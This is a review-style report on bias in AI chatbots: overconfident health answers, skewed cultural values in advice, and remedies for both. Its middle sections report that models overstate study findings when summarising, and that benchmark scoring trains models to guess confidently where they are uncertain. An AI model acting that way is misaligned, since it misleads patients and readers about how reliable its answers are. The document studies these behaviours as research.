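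### Summaries that drop a study's limits

A chatbot can also add certainty when it summarises research. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes that make a finding broader: dropping the number or group of people studied, turning a past result into a present-tense fact, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

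In one example, a trial found that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom also took other diabetes drugs. Llama 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, without mentioning the 26 weeks or the comparison with a placebo.

Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 contained at least one broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many of the models' summaries of the same abstracts contained one.

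| Model | Asked for a summary | Also told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

An instruction to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse in every model that received it, except Claude. The researchers could only guess why.

Some of the changes are trivial. One summary, for example, says coffee "does not significantly increase" early heartbeats, where the original said it "did not". The percentages therefore exaggerate how often a reader would be misled. But human experts who summarised full articles for doctors did not significantly broaden the findings, and the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles.

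When a summary omits details, it does the most harm to people whom the research left out. If a trial excluded pregnant women and the summary says only that the drug is safe, a pregnant reader can't tell from it that the trial didn't test the drug on women like her.

### Does the training text cause the overconfidence?

The training text may be one cause, but it probably isn't the only one. Scientists often generalise beyond their own results, and Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may pick up the habit from what scientists write. But Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, even though its training text probably overlaps a great deal with that of the other models. The instruction to avoid inaccuracies also changed the results, although the training text stayed the same.

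Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* why pretraining alone tends to produce well-calibrated models. During pretraining, a model is penalized by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose it gives 90% to continuations that turn out right 70% of the time, and 10% to the alternative. Its average penalty is −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1, or 0.76. Lowering the 90% to 70% would reduce the penalty to 0.61. Training keeps adjusting the probabilities in this way until they match how often each continuation appears.

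OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after the later stages of training.

The training text can still contribute to overconfidence. If a corpus repeats a mistake, a model calibrated to that corpus can be overconfident about the world. Rare facts also cause errors. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The calculation applies to facts that follow no pattern, which the model can't work out from the rest of the text.

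A model could still answer "I don't know", but most tests of models discourage it. They typically give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore averages 0.2 points by guessing and zero by admitting doubt. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit at most. Developers who train models to score well on such tests in effect train them to guess.

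A penalty for wrong answers would change the incentive. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a model with a chance *p* of being right scores on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The average score for answering is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering and should say it does not know. The argument explains why guessing can raise a model's score, but the paper includes no experiment that trains a model under both scoring rules to measure how much of today's overconfidence comes from grading.

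People's preferences may also make chatbots sound too certain. Peters and Chin-Yee cite research in which preference training made models more helpful but also overconfident, and they suspect that raters give lower scores to answers that hedge. Even a slight preference for confident answers could have a large effect, because preference training can amplify a small majority among raters. Users show a similar preference. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), people said that clear explanations and an objective tone made them trust AI answers more.

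Further training can also reduce a model's overconfidence without making it more knowledgeable. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to state their confidence more accurately when answering questions about medical images. Calibration error fell by at least 60%, while accuracy stayed about the same. Greater knowledge does not guarantee better calibration, either. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), larger models generally answered more image questions correctly, but their calibration did not improve correspondingly.

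Gaps in the training text probably have more influence on which answers are most overconfident. In the rare-disease tests, one small model overstated its accuracy most for patients with ultra-rare diseases. Applying the same correction to every answer, as the temperature adjustment does, would probably leave the model overconfident about those patients.

### Do caveats help?

Some users notice when a chatbot sounds too sure. "It sounds so sure, but I don't know if it's right," one participant said in *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026). Five of the 15 participants checked the answers against familiar health websites.

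Trained and experienced people can also accept wrong answers from chatbots. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested chatbots with India's community health workers, using some cases where the right answer was unclear or disputed. In these cases, the workers accepted 61.7% of the wrong answers. When the chatbot used the formal style of a health department, they accepted only 7.1% of its wrong answers and still followed 88.9% of its right ones. The exact size of this effect is uncertain, but it suggests that presentation can help people judge an answer as well as make them trust it.

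A wrong answer does the most harm if it replaces a visit to a doctor. Cha cites a West Health and Gallup survey in which 14% of people who used AI for health information said its answers had led them to skip a provider visit they would otherwise have made. The survey does not show how many of them needed the visit. Heart disease can cause pain similar to heartburn, but *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in eClinicalMedicine, describes chatbots that called heartburn probably harmless without considering the patient's history.

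Adding a caveat to every answer, the simplest response to overconfidence, gives users no information about which answers are wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user accepts them all. If the same warning on every answer makes her reject half of them at random, she accepts 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones. A fifth of the answers she accepts are still wrong, and she has rejected 40 right ones. If the chatbot instead warns her about only 20 answers, 15 of them wrong, and she rejects all 20, she accepts 75 right answers and five wrong ones.

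Research on users gives some support to both sides. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people accept fewer answers without making their decisions more accurate. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which similar phrases reduced reliance on wrong answers. These findings can both be true, since users who accept fewer answers overall also accept fewer wrong ones. The same review cites a study by Xu and colleagues in which well-judged expressions of doubt led to better performance than too little or too much confidence.

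The wording of a caveat can also mislead readers. People differ widely in what they take "very confident" to mean, as *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that models were generally consistent when they put a calculated risk into words, but the words did not match the size of the risk. Using numbers avoids some of this confusion if the chatbot has reliable ones.

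A useful answer would tell the patient in the survival example that about 90 in 100 people with her cancer are alive after five years, but only 70 in 100 of those with the fast-growing form. It would add that her laboratory report should identify which form she has. She would then know why the average may not apply to her and how to find out, which she would not learn from "90%, but please consult a doctor".

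## Whose values do chatbots express on social questions?

Chatbots' advice on family and marriage tends to favour personal choice, and its opinions do not match those of any national majority. In an early test, one OpenAI model answered survey questions like a typical American liberal or moderate. When newer models were offered ten answers, each reflecting a different culture, they most often picked the Nordic one. How far the advice departs from opinion in the user's own country is less clear, because the study that measured this most directly appears to have used the wrong survey questions.

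### How opinion polls became a test

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 Pew polls of American adults. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model gave to every answer letter. They then compared these probabilities with the share of people who had chosen each option, both in the whole country and in 60 groups defined by characteristics such as age, religion, income and politics.

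Most of the answer options have an order, running for example from "a great deal" to "not at all", so a model that is one step away from public opinion should score better than one that is three steps away. The researchers calculated *W*, the smallest average number of steps needed to turn one set of percentages into the other. For a question with *N* options, the score is

match = 1 − *W* / (*N* − 1)

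A score of 1 means the two sets are identical. Suppose 40% of people choose the first of four options, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. If a model always chooses the first, *W* is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3, or 1, and the model scores 0.67. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.83, although it has no information about public opinion. This may be why ada, an early OpenAI model without preference training, scored highest of the nine with every political and income group.

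None of the models closely matched the views of the American public as a whole. Even the least typical of the 60 groups came closer than any model did. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change.

Models that had only been pretrained best matched the views of people with lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's later models, which had also learned from human feedback, best matched those of people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. All the models were a poor match for people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. Santurkar and colleagues note that almost none of the raters OpenAI described for an earlier model were over 65. This is consistent with the poor match for older people, but OpenAI has not said who rated the models in the test. The differences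 between groups were modest. The newest model, text-davinci-003, scored 0.72 for its match with liberals and 0.66 for its match with very conservative people.

This model typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and its approval of Joe Biden was above 99%. Majority-default collapse means putting nearly all the probability on one answer when the people surveyed are divided. The model's default was the most common answer among liberals and moderates, which was not always the most common answer in the country. A test that looked only at the top answer would have rated the model as highly representative of Democrats, even though the model left out the disagreements among them.

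Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group made its answers match that group's a little better, but the models still matched some groups better than others. On religion, text-davinci-003's answers were closer to those of conservatives, so the models weren't consistently liberal.

### What later studies found

Later work found a similar narrowing on health questions. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. In seven, the probabilities became more concentrated on one answer, an effect that preference training can have. For a small Qwen model, average entropy fell from 1.46 to 0.43. The versions without assistant training also tended to match the spread of human answers better.

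Other researchers looked beyond the United States. Many rated answers on a scale from individualist (putting a person's own wishes first) to collectivist (putting duties to family or community first). In 2023, Yong Cao and colleagues gave ChatGPT a standard cultural values questionnaire in five languages and found its answers strongly individualist in all of them. But in later studies, GPT-4 gave more weight to relationships when prompted in Chinese, and two Chinese models were more collectivist than GPT-4.

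Few people ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, and the answers it gives on one may differ from its advice to someone with a problem at home.

### Advice for people in ten countries

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, April 2026) tested chatbots' advice by putting ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users in ten countries.

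In one dilemma, a woman's husband of six months expects her to give up the career she built before the wedding and look after the household, and both families agree with him. She wants to keep her career and asks what to do. For India, each model answered three versions of this question: one in Hindi, one in Hindi with the sentence "I am from India", and one in English with the same sentence.

Two other models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, scored every reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the study averaged their scores. It then subtracted a score for Indian opinion, based on one question in the World Values Survey. The paper's table gives Indian opinion a score of 1.0 for this dilemma, so a reply that scored 3.9 would be 2.9 points more individualist than Indian opinion. (The paper's own worked example uses 2.08, which seems to be India's average across several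 survey questions.)

Across all 840 replies, the advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than the survey scores. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. It was widest for dilemmas about marriage and women's careers. When a user asked whether to challenge a manager's bad decision, the advice was slightly more deferential than the survey scores. Nigeria had the largest gap, at 1.85 points. Japan was the only country for which the advice was more collectivist than the survey scores, by 0.43 points. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to outdated stereotypes of Japan in the training text.

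The paper's tables contain enough information to work out both sides of the comparison for each country.

| Country | Average score of advice | Average survey score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.9 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.2 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.2 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.9 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.8 |
| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.7 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.6 |
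| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.5 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.2 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.4 |

Nigerian and Japanese users got advice with similar scores, so their gaps differ almost entirely because their survey scores differ. Americans also got advice that was more individualist than their survey score, and their gap was nearly as large as the gap for Indians. The models therefore weren't simply giving everyone the American public's opinions.

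### Why the size of the gap is uncertain

The survey scores have a serious problem because the study's labels for three World Values Survey questions don't match the questionnaire. The study labels Q45 "divorce", but Q45 asks whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. Q71, labeled "authority", asks about confidence in the government, and Q75, labeled "gender", asks about confidence in universities. The question about whether divorce is justifiable is Q185. The scores fit the questionnaire better than the study's labels. On Q71, China is at one end of the scale and Mexico and Brazil are at or near the other, a plausible pattern for trust in government.

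If the study used the questions it lists, it compared advice about the Indian woman's career with Indians' trust in universities. The result for Japan would depend heavily on Japanese views on respect for authority and hardly at all on their views on marriage. The averages of 0.76, 1.85 and −0.43 would be weak evidence of whether advice matches local opinion.

Even with the right questions, one survey item is a weak measure of opinion on a whole dilemma. The study uses its "divorce" item to represent opinion on an arranged marriage, but a person can accept divorce and still think parents should choose a daughter's husband. The scales may not be comparable either. Nigeria's score of exactly 1.00 on this item would mean that every Nigerian surveyed gave the same extreme answer. The score more likely shows where Nigeria stands relative to other countries.

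The two judges' scores correlated only moderately (0.575), so one judge's scores explain about a third of the variation in the other's. The judges' instructions included the user's country but not the dilemma, so they may have scored the same advice differently for a Nigerian and a German. Both judges may also share the individualist lean they were supposed to detect. The study has a single author, covers only ten dilemmas, and used machine translation without checks by native speakers.

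The scores for the advice do not depend on the survey. They are above the midpoint of 3 for every country, though only just for India, so the two judges did find an individualist lean. That lean isn't necessarily a fault. The woman has said she wants to keep her career, so advice that helps her do so fits her wishes. In another dilemma, a person has had severe anxiety for almost a year, a doctor has recommended a therapist, and the family thinks therapy would bring shame. Advice to see the therapist would probably count as individualist, but it would also follow the doctor's recommendation.

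### Ten answers to the same question

In *CCD-Bench*, Rahman and Salam (2026) had 17 models choose between answers reflecting different cultures' values, which avoided the need for survey scores. They used 2,182 questions about everyday life, such as how a family should share its responsibilities. For each question, OpenAI's o3 wrote ten one-sentence answers, each based on the values of a different group of countries from GLOBE, a study of culture in 62 societies. Human reviewers checked the answers, and the models then picked the best one without seeing which culture each answer represented.

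If the models chose at random, they would pick each culture's answer 10% of the time. They chose the Nordic answer 20.2% of the time on average, and every model chose it more often than any other. Its share ranged from 16.1% for a model from the Canadian company Cohere to 30.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet, and it was highest on questions about family. Germanic Europe came next with 12.4%, followed by Sub-Saharan Africa with 11.5% and the English-speaking countries with 11.3%. The models chose the answers for Eastern Europe and for the Middle East and North Africa less than 6% of the time each.

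A count of the training text would predict a different result. About half the pages in C4 came from servers in the United States, yet the answer for English-speaking countries did only slightly better than chance. The models' reasons also don't fit a simple picture of individualism. The models cited loyalty to family or another close group in 38% of their explanations, more than any other value, and equality between men and women in only 6%.

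Rahman and Salam did not ask people to make the same choices, so their study is good evidence that models share a preference but doesn't show that the models' users would choose differently. The Nordic answers tend to recommend consensus and equality, which many people elsewhere might like too. It is also possible that o3 wrote those answers better, and asking all the questions in English may have influenced the choices.

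### Does the advice change with the language?

*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, August 2026) reports a test of whether the language of a question affects the advice chatbots give. Won and Hu took 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language forum and put them to eight models in 13 languages. Separately, they asked the questions in English but told the model to answer as a native speaker of another language. Each model also had to say whether the person should confront the problem, withdraw from it, or try something less direct, such as mediation or a compromise.

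| How the model answered | Confront | Withdraw | Something less direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 34.1% | 13.9% | 52.0% |
| In another language | 28.8% | 13.5% | 57.6% |
| In English, as a native speaker of that language | 32.3% | 14.3% | 53.4% |

In one case, a woman complains that her boyfriend answers all criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's Korean reply suggested she tell him that she hoped he would not hear her words as an attack. When it answered in English as a native Korean speaker, it suggested she tell him to take responsibility.

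The language changed the recommended action by about five percentage points, which is small compared with the differences between individual questions. Pretending to be a native speaker reproduced only about a third of the drop in confrontation. Won and Hu caution that no one has compared either version with what Korean speakers would advise. The questions also came from an English-language forum, so they may leave out problems that are common elsewhere.

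Jeripity Venkata's study found no consistent effect of language. When the user's country stayed the same, Claude was slightly more collectivist in the local language than in English, Gemini was slightly more individualist, and GPT-5.4 showed no clear difference. Users therefore can't assume that switching languages will bring the advice closer to local custom.

### Family decisions and traditional remedies

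For VITAL, Shetty and colleagues collected more than 18,000 health questions and situations on which people with different values disagree. One item is "Abstain from vaccination", and the relevant values include health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. A good answer should mention all three.

Most answers left out more than half of the relevant values. ChatGPT's answers covered 27% on average, or 32% when the researchers told it to reflect different views. A small Google model called Gemma, given the same instruction, had the best result at 41%. These percentages are probably too low. A program checked each sentence separately to see whether it expressed a value, which favoured long answers and could miss a sentence that combined several arguments. The models are also old, and all the items were in English.

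In *CCBENCH*, Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) tested whether models adapt to values a patient has revealed in earlier conversations. They created 60 fictional patients from six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. Some followed a custom, such as letting the family make medical decisions or using herbal remedies alongside prescribed drugs, and others from the same culture avoided it. The models saw 18 earlier conversations with a patient and then answered a health question. A checklist recorded whether the answer suited that patient's habits.

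GPT-5.2's answers met 6.5% of the checklist items for customs that patients followed and 51.7% of the items for customs they avoided. Without the earlier conversations, its answers met 3.5% and 47.3%. The model therefore did better with patients who avoided a custom mainly because its standard answer already suited them. When the researchers told it directly which customs each patient followed, it still met only 22.2% of the items for those customs.

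A low score for following customs is not always a failure. One of the listed Chinese customs is to stop taking a prescribed drug once the symptoms have gone. This is dangerous with some drugs, so a good answer would explain the risk instead of accommodating the habit. Answers about herbal remedies also need care. If a patient taking the blood thinner warfarin also uses ginkgo, for example, a chatbot should warn about bleeding, which it can do without dismissing traditional medicine.

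The test also relied heavily on GPT-5.2, which took part in the simulated conversations, wrote the checklists and graded the answers, including its own. Its grades matched those of two human annotators 62% and 64% of the time, while the annotators matched each other 74% of the time. This makes the exact percentages uncertain, but the gap between the two kinds of patient is large and appeared in all five models.

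### Minority opinions in a public consultation

Governments and citizens' assemblies can use models to summarise thousands of public comments. If the summary leaves out unusual opinions, officials may never hear them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested this with 1,000 opinions from Americans on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed their lives. Various models summarised each set, and a program trained on human ratings scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

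People had also said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model was worse at representing those who said it differed. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers then used software to find opinions with unusual content, whether or not the people who held them considered them unusual. One person, for example, argued that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. Most models also represented these opinions less well, with average gaps of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the gap was at most 0.002.

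The two methods found mostly different people. Many of those who thought they were in a minority held common opinions but expressed them with doubt, and a summary can easily leave out an opinion that begins "I'm not sure".

Missing training text can't easily explain this result, because the comments given to the models included every opinion. However, the gaps are small, and the scoring program agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of about 0.48). A short summary of 1,000 comments also has to leave something out, and the study did not compare the models with human summarisers, who might have left out the same opinions.

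### When the people nearby are more biased

Some users ask chatbots for advice because chatbots are removed from local opinion. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in November, asked 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, how they used chatbots for questions about relationships, mental health, and gender or sexual health. Some thought chatbots were less biased than the people around them. A lesbian in a rural, religious area, who had considered asking a chatbot about identifying as non-binary, said she would feel more comfortable with "an unbiased, non-judging chatbot" than with a person there. A gay man had used Gemini to explore whether he could be happy with a family. Others turned to chatbots because they had not come out or could not afford a therapist.

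Even so, LGBTQ+ participants were 8.5 percentage points less likely than the others to have asked a chatbot for help, averaged over 15 situations, though the uncertainty range just includes zero. Among LGBTQ+ participants, 33% of those who were transgender felt positive about chatbots, compared with 73% of those who were not. Some participants worried that companies or governments might learn their identity.

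The survey recorded people's impressions of chatbots and did not test the answers. Its sample was small, and only 13 participants were not LGBTQ+. A chatbot can seem unbiased because it agrees with the user, and several participants complained about this. Models have also recommended far more mental health assessments for transgender emergency patients than for patients with no stated identity, and a single patient could not see this difference. Still, for the woman in the rural area, a chatbot that matched local opinion would be no better than asking a neighbour.

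### Should advice follow local opinion?

None of these studies asked users in different countries which advice they would want, so developers can't tell from a gap between chatbot advice and local opinion whether they should close it. *DeliberationBench* (2026) includes several competing proposals. One is that chatbots should present the arguments on a topic by drawing on organisations in the user's country, regardless of those organisations' human rights records. Another adds an exception for views that conflict with fundamental human rights or marginalise some groups.

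The main argument for following local opinion is that the user has to live with the consequences. If the newly married woman keeps her job, she may face years of conflict with her husband and his parents, and a model trained mostly on American text may understate how hard that would be for her. Another concern is power, because if a few companies advise hundreds of millions of people, their values could gradually displace others.

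But it is unclear whose opinion counts as local. A lawyer in Mumbai and her grandmother in a village may disagree on most social questions, and a national average might not describe either of them. Following the majority in each country would also reproduce majority bias on a smaller scale, to the disadvantage of people who hold minority views there.

A chatbot could follow the user's own values instead, helping one woman keep her job and another leave hers, but it would need to know those values. The CCBench results suggest that models adapt poorly even when they have this information, and guessing from a user's nationality would bring back stereotypes. Asking the user is more reliable, but people's wishes can depend on what seems possible, which philosophers call adaptive preferences. A woman may say she doesn't mind giving up work because she sees no way to keep it. The advice may also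 change the values it is supposed to follow. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that using language models temporarily shifts people's priorities towards a personal focus.

Others argue that chatbots should defend certain principles, such as personal autonomy, even where most people disagree. This would protect people whom the local majority treats badly, including the person whose family forbids therapy. Critics reply that some cultures value autonomy more than others do, and that a company in California has no special authority to decide how much it should matter to everyone.

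Part of this disagreement comes from two meanings of autonomy. It can mean that people should put their own wishes before their family's, or only that each adult should make her own decisions. A Burmese patient who wants her eldest son to choose her treatment rejects the first idea, but she is still making her own decision. A chatbot that urges her to decide alone is imposing a value she does not share, but it can respect her decision by suggesting that she bring her son to the appointment and tell the doctor what she wants.

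Cases where one person wants to decide for another are harder. Suppose the husband asks the chatbot how to make his wife give up her job. He thinks she should, and most people around them may agree, so a chatbot that followed either his values or local opinion would help him. It has a reason to refuse only if it treats the decision as hers. Even someone who wants advice to fit local customs would find this principle difficult to give up, because without it the chatbot would help whichever spouse asked. But the principle is narrow and doesn't justify telling the wife that her career should come first.

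## What reduces the skew, and at what cost?

Several remedies reduce part of the skew, but none has been shown to remove it from a leading chatbot. The best evidence is for remedies that act when the chatbot is in use. In a randomised study, a chatbot that asked people about themselves before advising them gave answers that suited them better. Changes to the training text or to preference training could reach every user at once, but researchers have tested them mainly on small or specialised models.

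### Adding text and changing filters

Developers can add text on subjects the corpus neglects. The clearest gain so far came when developers added artificial cases to RaDaR, the rare-disease model. However, RaDaR is a specialist model, and repeating the experiment on a leading chatbot would be expensive because its developer would have to train it twice, with and without the added text.

A little extra text may not help much. The formula that Smith and colleagues fitted to models' recall of scholarly references predicts a score of 0.18 for a model with 100 billion parameters on a topic with 32 published works. Ten times as many works would raise the score only to 0.25, and few rare diseases will get that many more papers. The formula describes differences between existing topics, so it is a rough guide to what new text would do. Artificial cases are much cheaper than new papers, but they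 can only repeat what databases already record, including the mistakes, and they can't fill a gap in medical research.

Changing the filters costs less because the text already exists. A developer could drop a blocklist like C4's and check pages individually instead. This would either let more abuse and pornography into the corpus or require more spending on checks. Nobody has yet measured how much it would reduce the skew.

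### Keeping minority answers in preference training

Ordinary preference training turns a modest majority among raters into near-certainty because a single number, β, does two jobs. It sets how close the model stays to its starting point and also how evenly the model spreads its probability over different answers. Soft Preference Learning, the variant that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives each job its own number. Training then looks for the model that makes this quantity as large as possible:

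average reward + α H(π) − β H(π, π₀)

π is the model being trained and π₀ is the starting model. H(π) is the entropy of the trained model's answers, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. H(π, π₀) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the trained model gives answers to which the starting model gave low probability. When α equals β, the formula is the one used in ordinary preference training.

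For two answers, A and B, the solution is

x / (1 − x) = (x₀ / (1 − x₀))^(β/α) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/α)

As before, p is the share of raters who prefer A, and x₀ and x are the model's probabilities of giving A before and after training. The table shows x for a model that starts out neutral.

| Raters who prefer A | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 88% | 73% | 60% | 55% |
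| 60% | 98% | 88% | 69% | 60% |
| 80% | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 94% | 80% |

At α = 1, the model reproduces the raters' split exactly if it started out neutral. Otherwise, some of its earlier lean remains. With β at 0.1, a model that began at 90/10 in favour of A would end at 83% instead of 80%.

Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning on versions of Mistral-7B, a small model. They collected 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and scored them on three measures of variety and three of quality. The method gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than raising the sampling temperature in all nine combinations of measures, and it beat every other sampling method they tried in six.

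Raising the temperature works badly because it acts on one token at a time. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being nonsense, a 200-token answer has an 18% chance of containing some. A temperature of 1.4 raises the chance per token to about 0.7% and the chance for the whole answer to 76%. Soft Preference Learning in effect adjusts the probability of whole answers, so it can make a sensible minority answer more likely without increasing nonsense as much.

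Quality still falls as α rises. The best results came from values between the ordinary setting and α = 1, so a developer who wanted fully proportional answers would get worse ones. On mathematics problems, the more varied models were less likely to be right at the first attempt. They did better than the ordinary version only when the problems were hard and they had many attempts, but a person with a health question usually sees only one answer. The method also preserves the raters' mistakes along with their real disagreements. The models' confidence in multiple-choice answers did become better calibrated, and their accuracy stayed about the same.

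Even a perfectly proportional model may still give each user only one side of a disagreement.

### Several views, one view or the whole spread

Researchers distinguish three aims for answers to questions of values. A chatbot can describe several reasonable views, adopt a view that the user requests, or match the spread of opinion in a population. The first could help the woman whose father has dementia by setting out the case for keeping her job, for leaving it and for sharing the care with relatives. If she has already decided that duty to parents comes first, she may want the second, which would give her advice based on that view. The third would be of little use to her, but it would help an official who needs to know how a country's families feel about care homes.

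*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes EthosAgents, a system meant to serve all three aims. For each question, a model invents six characters with different values, duties and roles, such as a public health official who wants to reduce harm across the population. Another model writes a comment from each character's point of view. The main model then summarises the comments, picks the one that fits the requested view, or averages the characters' probabilities for each answer.

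VISPA, a newer system by Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), changes the model's internal calculations instead. A classifier picks the six most relevant values from a list of 31, including tradition, honour and fairness. For each value, the researchers have already found a direction in the model's internal numbers that separates text expressing the value from text that does not. The system shifts the numbers in that direction while the model writes a comment, and a main model combines the six comments.

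Both teams used the VITAL health questions and measured the share of relevant values that the final answer covered.

| Main model | Unmodified | EthosAgents | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 20.8% | 23.1% | 35.9% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 19.4% | 22.3% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 18.9% | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 38.6% | 30.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 32.4% | 44.3% | 36.5% |
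| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 31.3% | 42.7% | 37.9% |
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 21.1% | 34.9% |

VISPA improved all seven models, while EthosAgents improved five but made Gemma and ChatGPT worse. Adding characters can therefore displace values that a model would otherwise have mentioned. Neither system reached 45% with any model, although the automated measure probably misses some values. Both need six drafts and a summary for every answer, which makes each reply slower and more expensive. The models tested are also old, and a current chatbot may cover more values when a user simply asks for the main arguments on each side.

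### Estimating how a country is divided

*Demographic Pluralism*, a method that Wu, Chen and colleagues at Amazon described in September 2026, is the newest attempt to match the spread of opinion. They wanted to estimate how the people of a country would answer a survey question without using any survey answers as training data.

The system first chooses characteristics that matter for the question. It always includes age and gender, and may add education, religion or ethnicity. It combines these into groups and estimates each group's size from public statistics. If 10% of adults are women over 65 and 30% of adults are Catholic, it estimates that 3% are Catholic women over 65, which is too low if older women are more often Catholic than other adults. It then drops combinations that a model labels implausible.

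Next, a model generates a typical member of each group and several opinions that such people might hold. For each opinion, a model assigns a probability to every answer in the survey. The system averages these probabilities within each group and then across groups.

The researchers tested the method with four small models on 28,763 question–country pairs. They measured the gap between estimated and surveyed opinion with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of percentages are identical. Compared with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models trained on text from different communities, the new method reduced the distance by 8.4% to 26.4%. The largest reduction was from 0.346 to 0.255, so a clear gap remained.

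Much of the improvement came on questions that divide people, where the older methods were more prone to majority-default collapse. If opinion is split 55 to 45 and the model gives the first answer 99%, it overstates that answer's share by 44 percentage points. Wu and colleagues counted a pair as divided if no answer had more than 60% support. By this standard, 56.8% of all pairs were divided, as were 41.8% of those in a subset drawn from VITAL. The VITAL figure doesn't measure how often people disagree on health questions, because the subset also includes questions about the environment and its creators chose questions that provoke disagreement. On questions with a clear majority, the new method stayed about as confident as the older ones, so it didn't just spread probability more evenly on every question.

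The system did much better when it wrote several opinions for each group. In a test with one of the models, allowing only one opinion per group raised the distance from 0.211 to 0.314. Surprisingly, the system did best when it gave every group equal weight, regardless of size. The researchers found that its estimates tended to be worse for groups with more weight, so equal weights reduced the effect of those errors. However, this would not normally be a good way to run a poll, because it counts a tiny group as heavily as a huge one.

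The invented people may also be stereotypes, and the step that drops implausible groups can remove real minorities. On the health and environment questions, the method took about three times as long as Modular Pluralism. Survey data can still be the better source where they exist, because training on real answers gave closer estimates for one of the four models. Wu and colleagues advise against using the method as a substitute for surveys or for consulting the people affected.

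Matching public opinion is a reasonable aim for questions of values but a bad one for medical facts. Suppose 30% of people in a country wrongly believe that a vaccine causes infertility. A health ministry planning a campaign needs to know this. But a chatbot that matched public opinion would tell 30 of every 100 women who asked about it that the vaccine causes infertility.

### Looking up the evidence

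A chatbot that can search can look up a rare fact instead of recalling it from training. Search was one of the additions that helped in the rare-disease studies, but the benefit depends on what the search finds.

To write a review for the organisation Cochrane, experts search for all the studies on a medical question and decide which are sound and relevant enough to include. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) compared the experts' choices with the studies that three chatbots retrieved in 720 answers.

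| Chatbot | Studies per answer | Share that Cochrane reviewers had included |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15.8 | 64.6% |
| Claude | 12.3 | 52.3% |
| Gemini | 3.9 | 69.0% |

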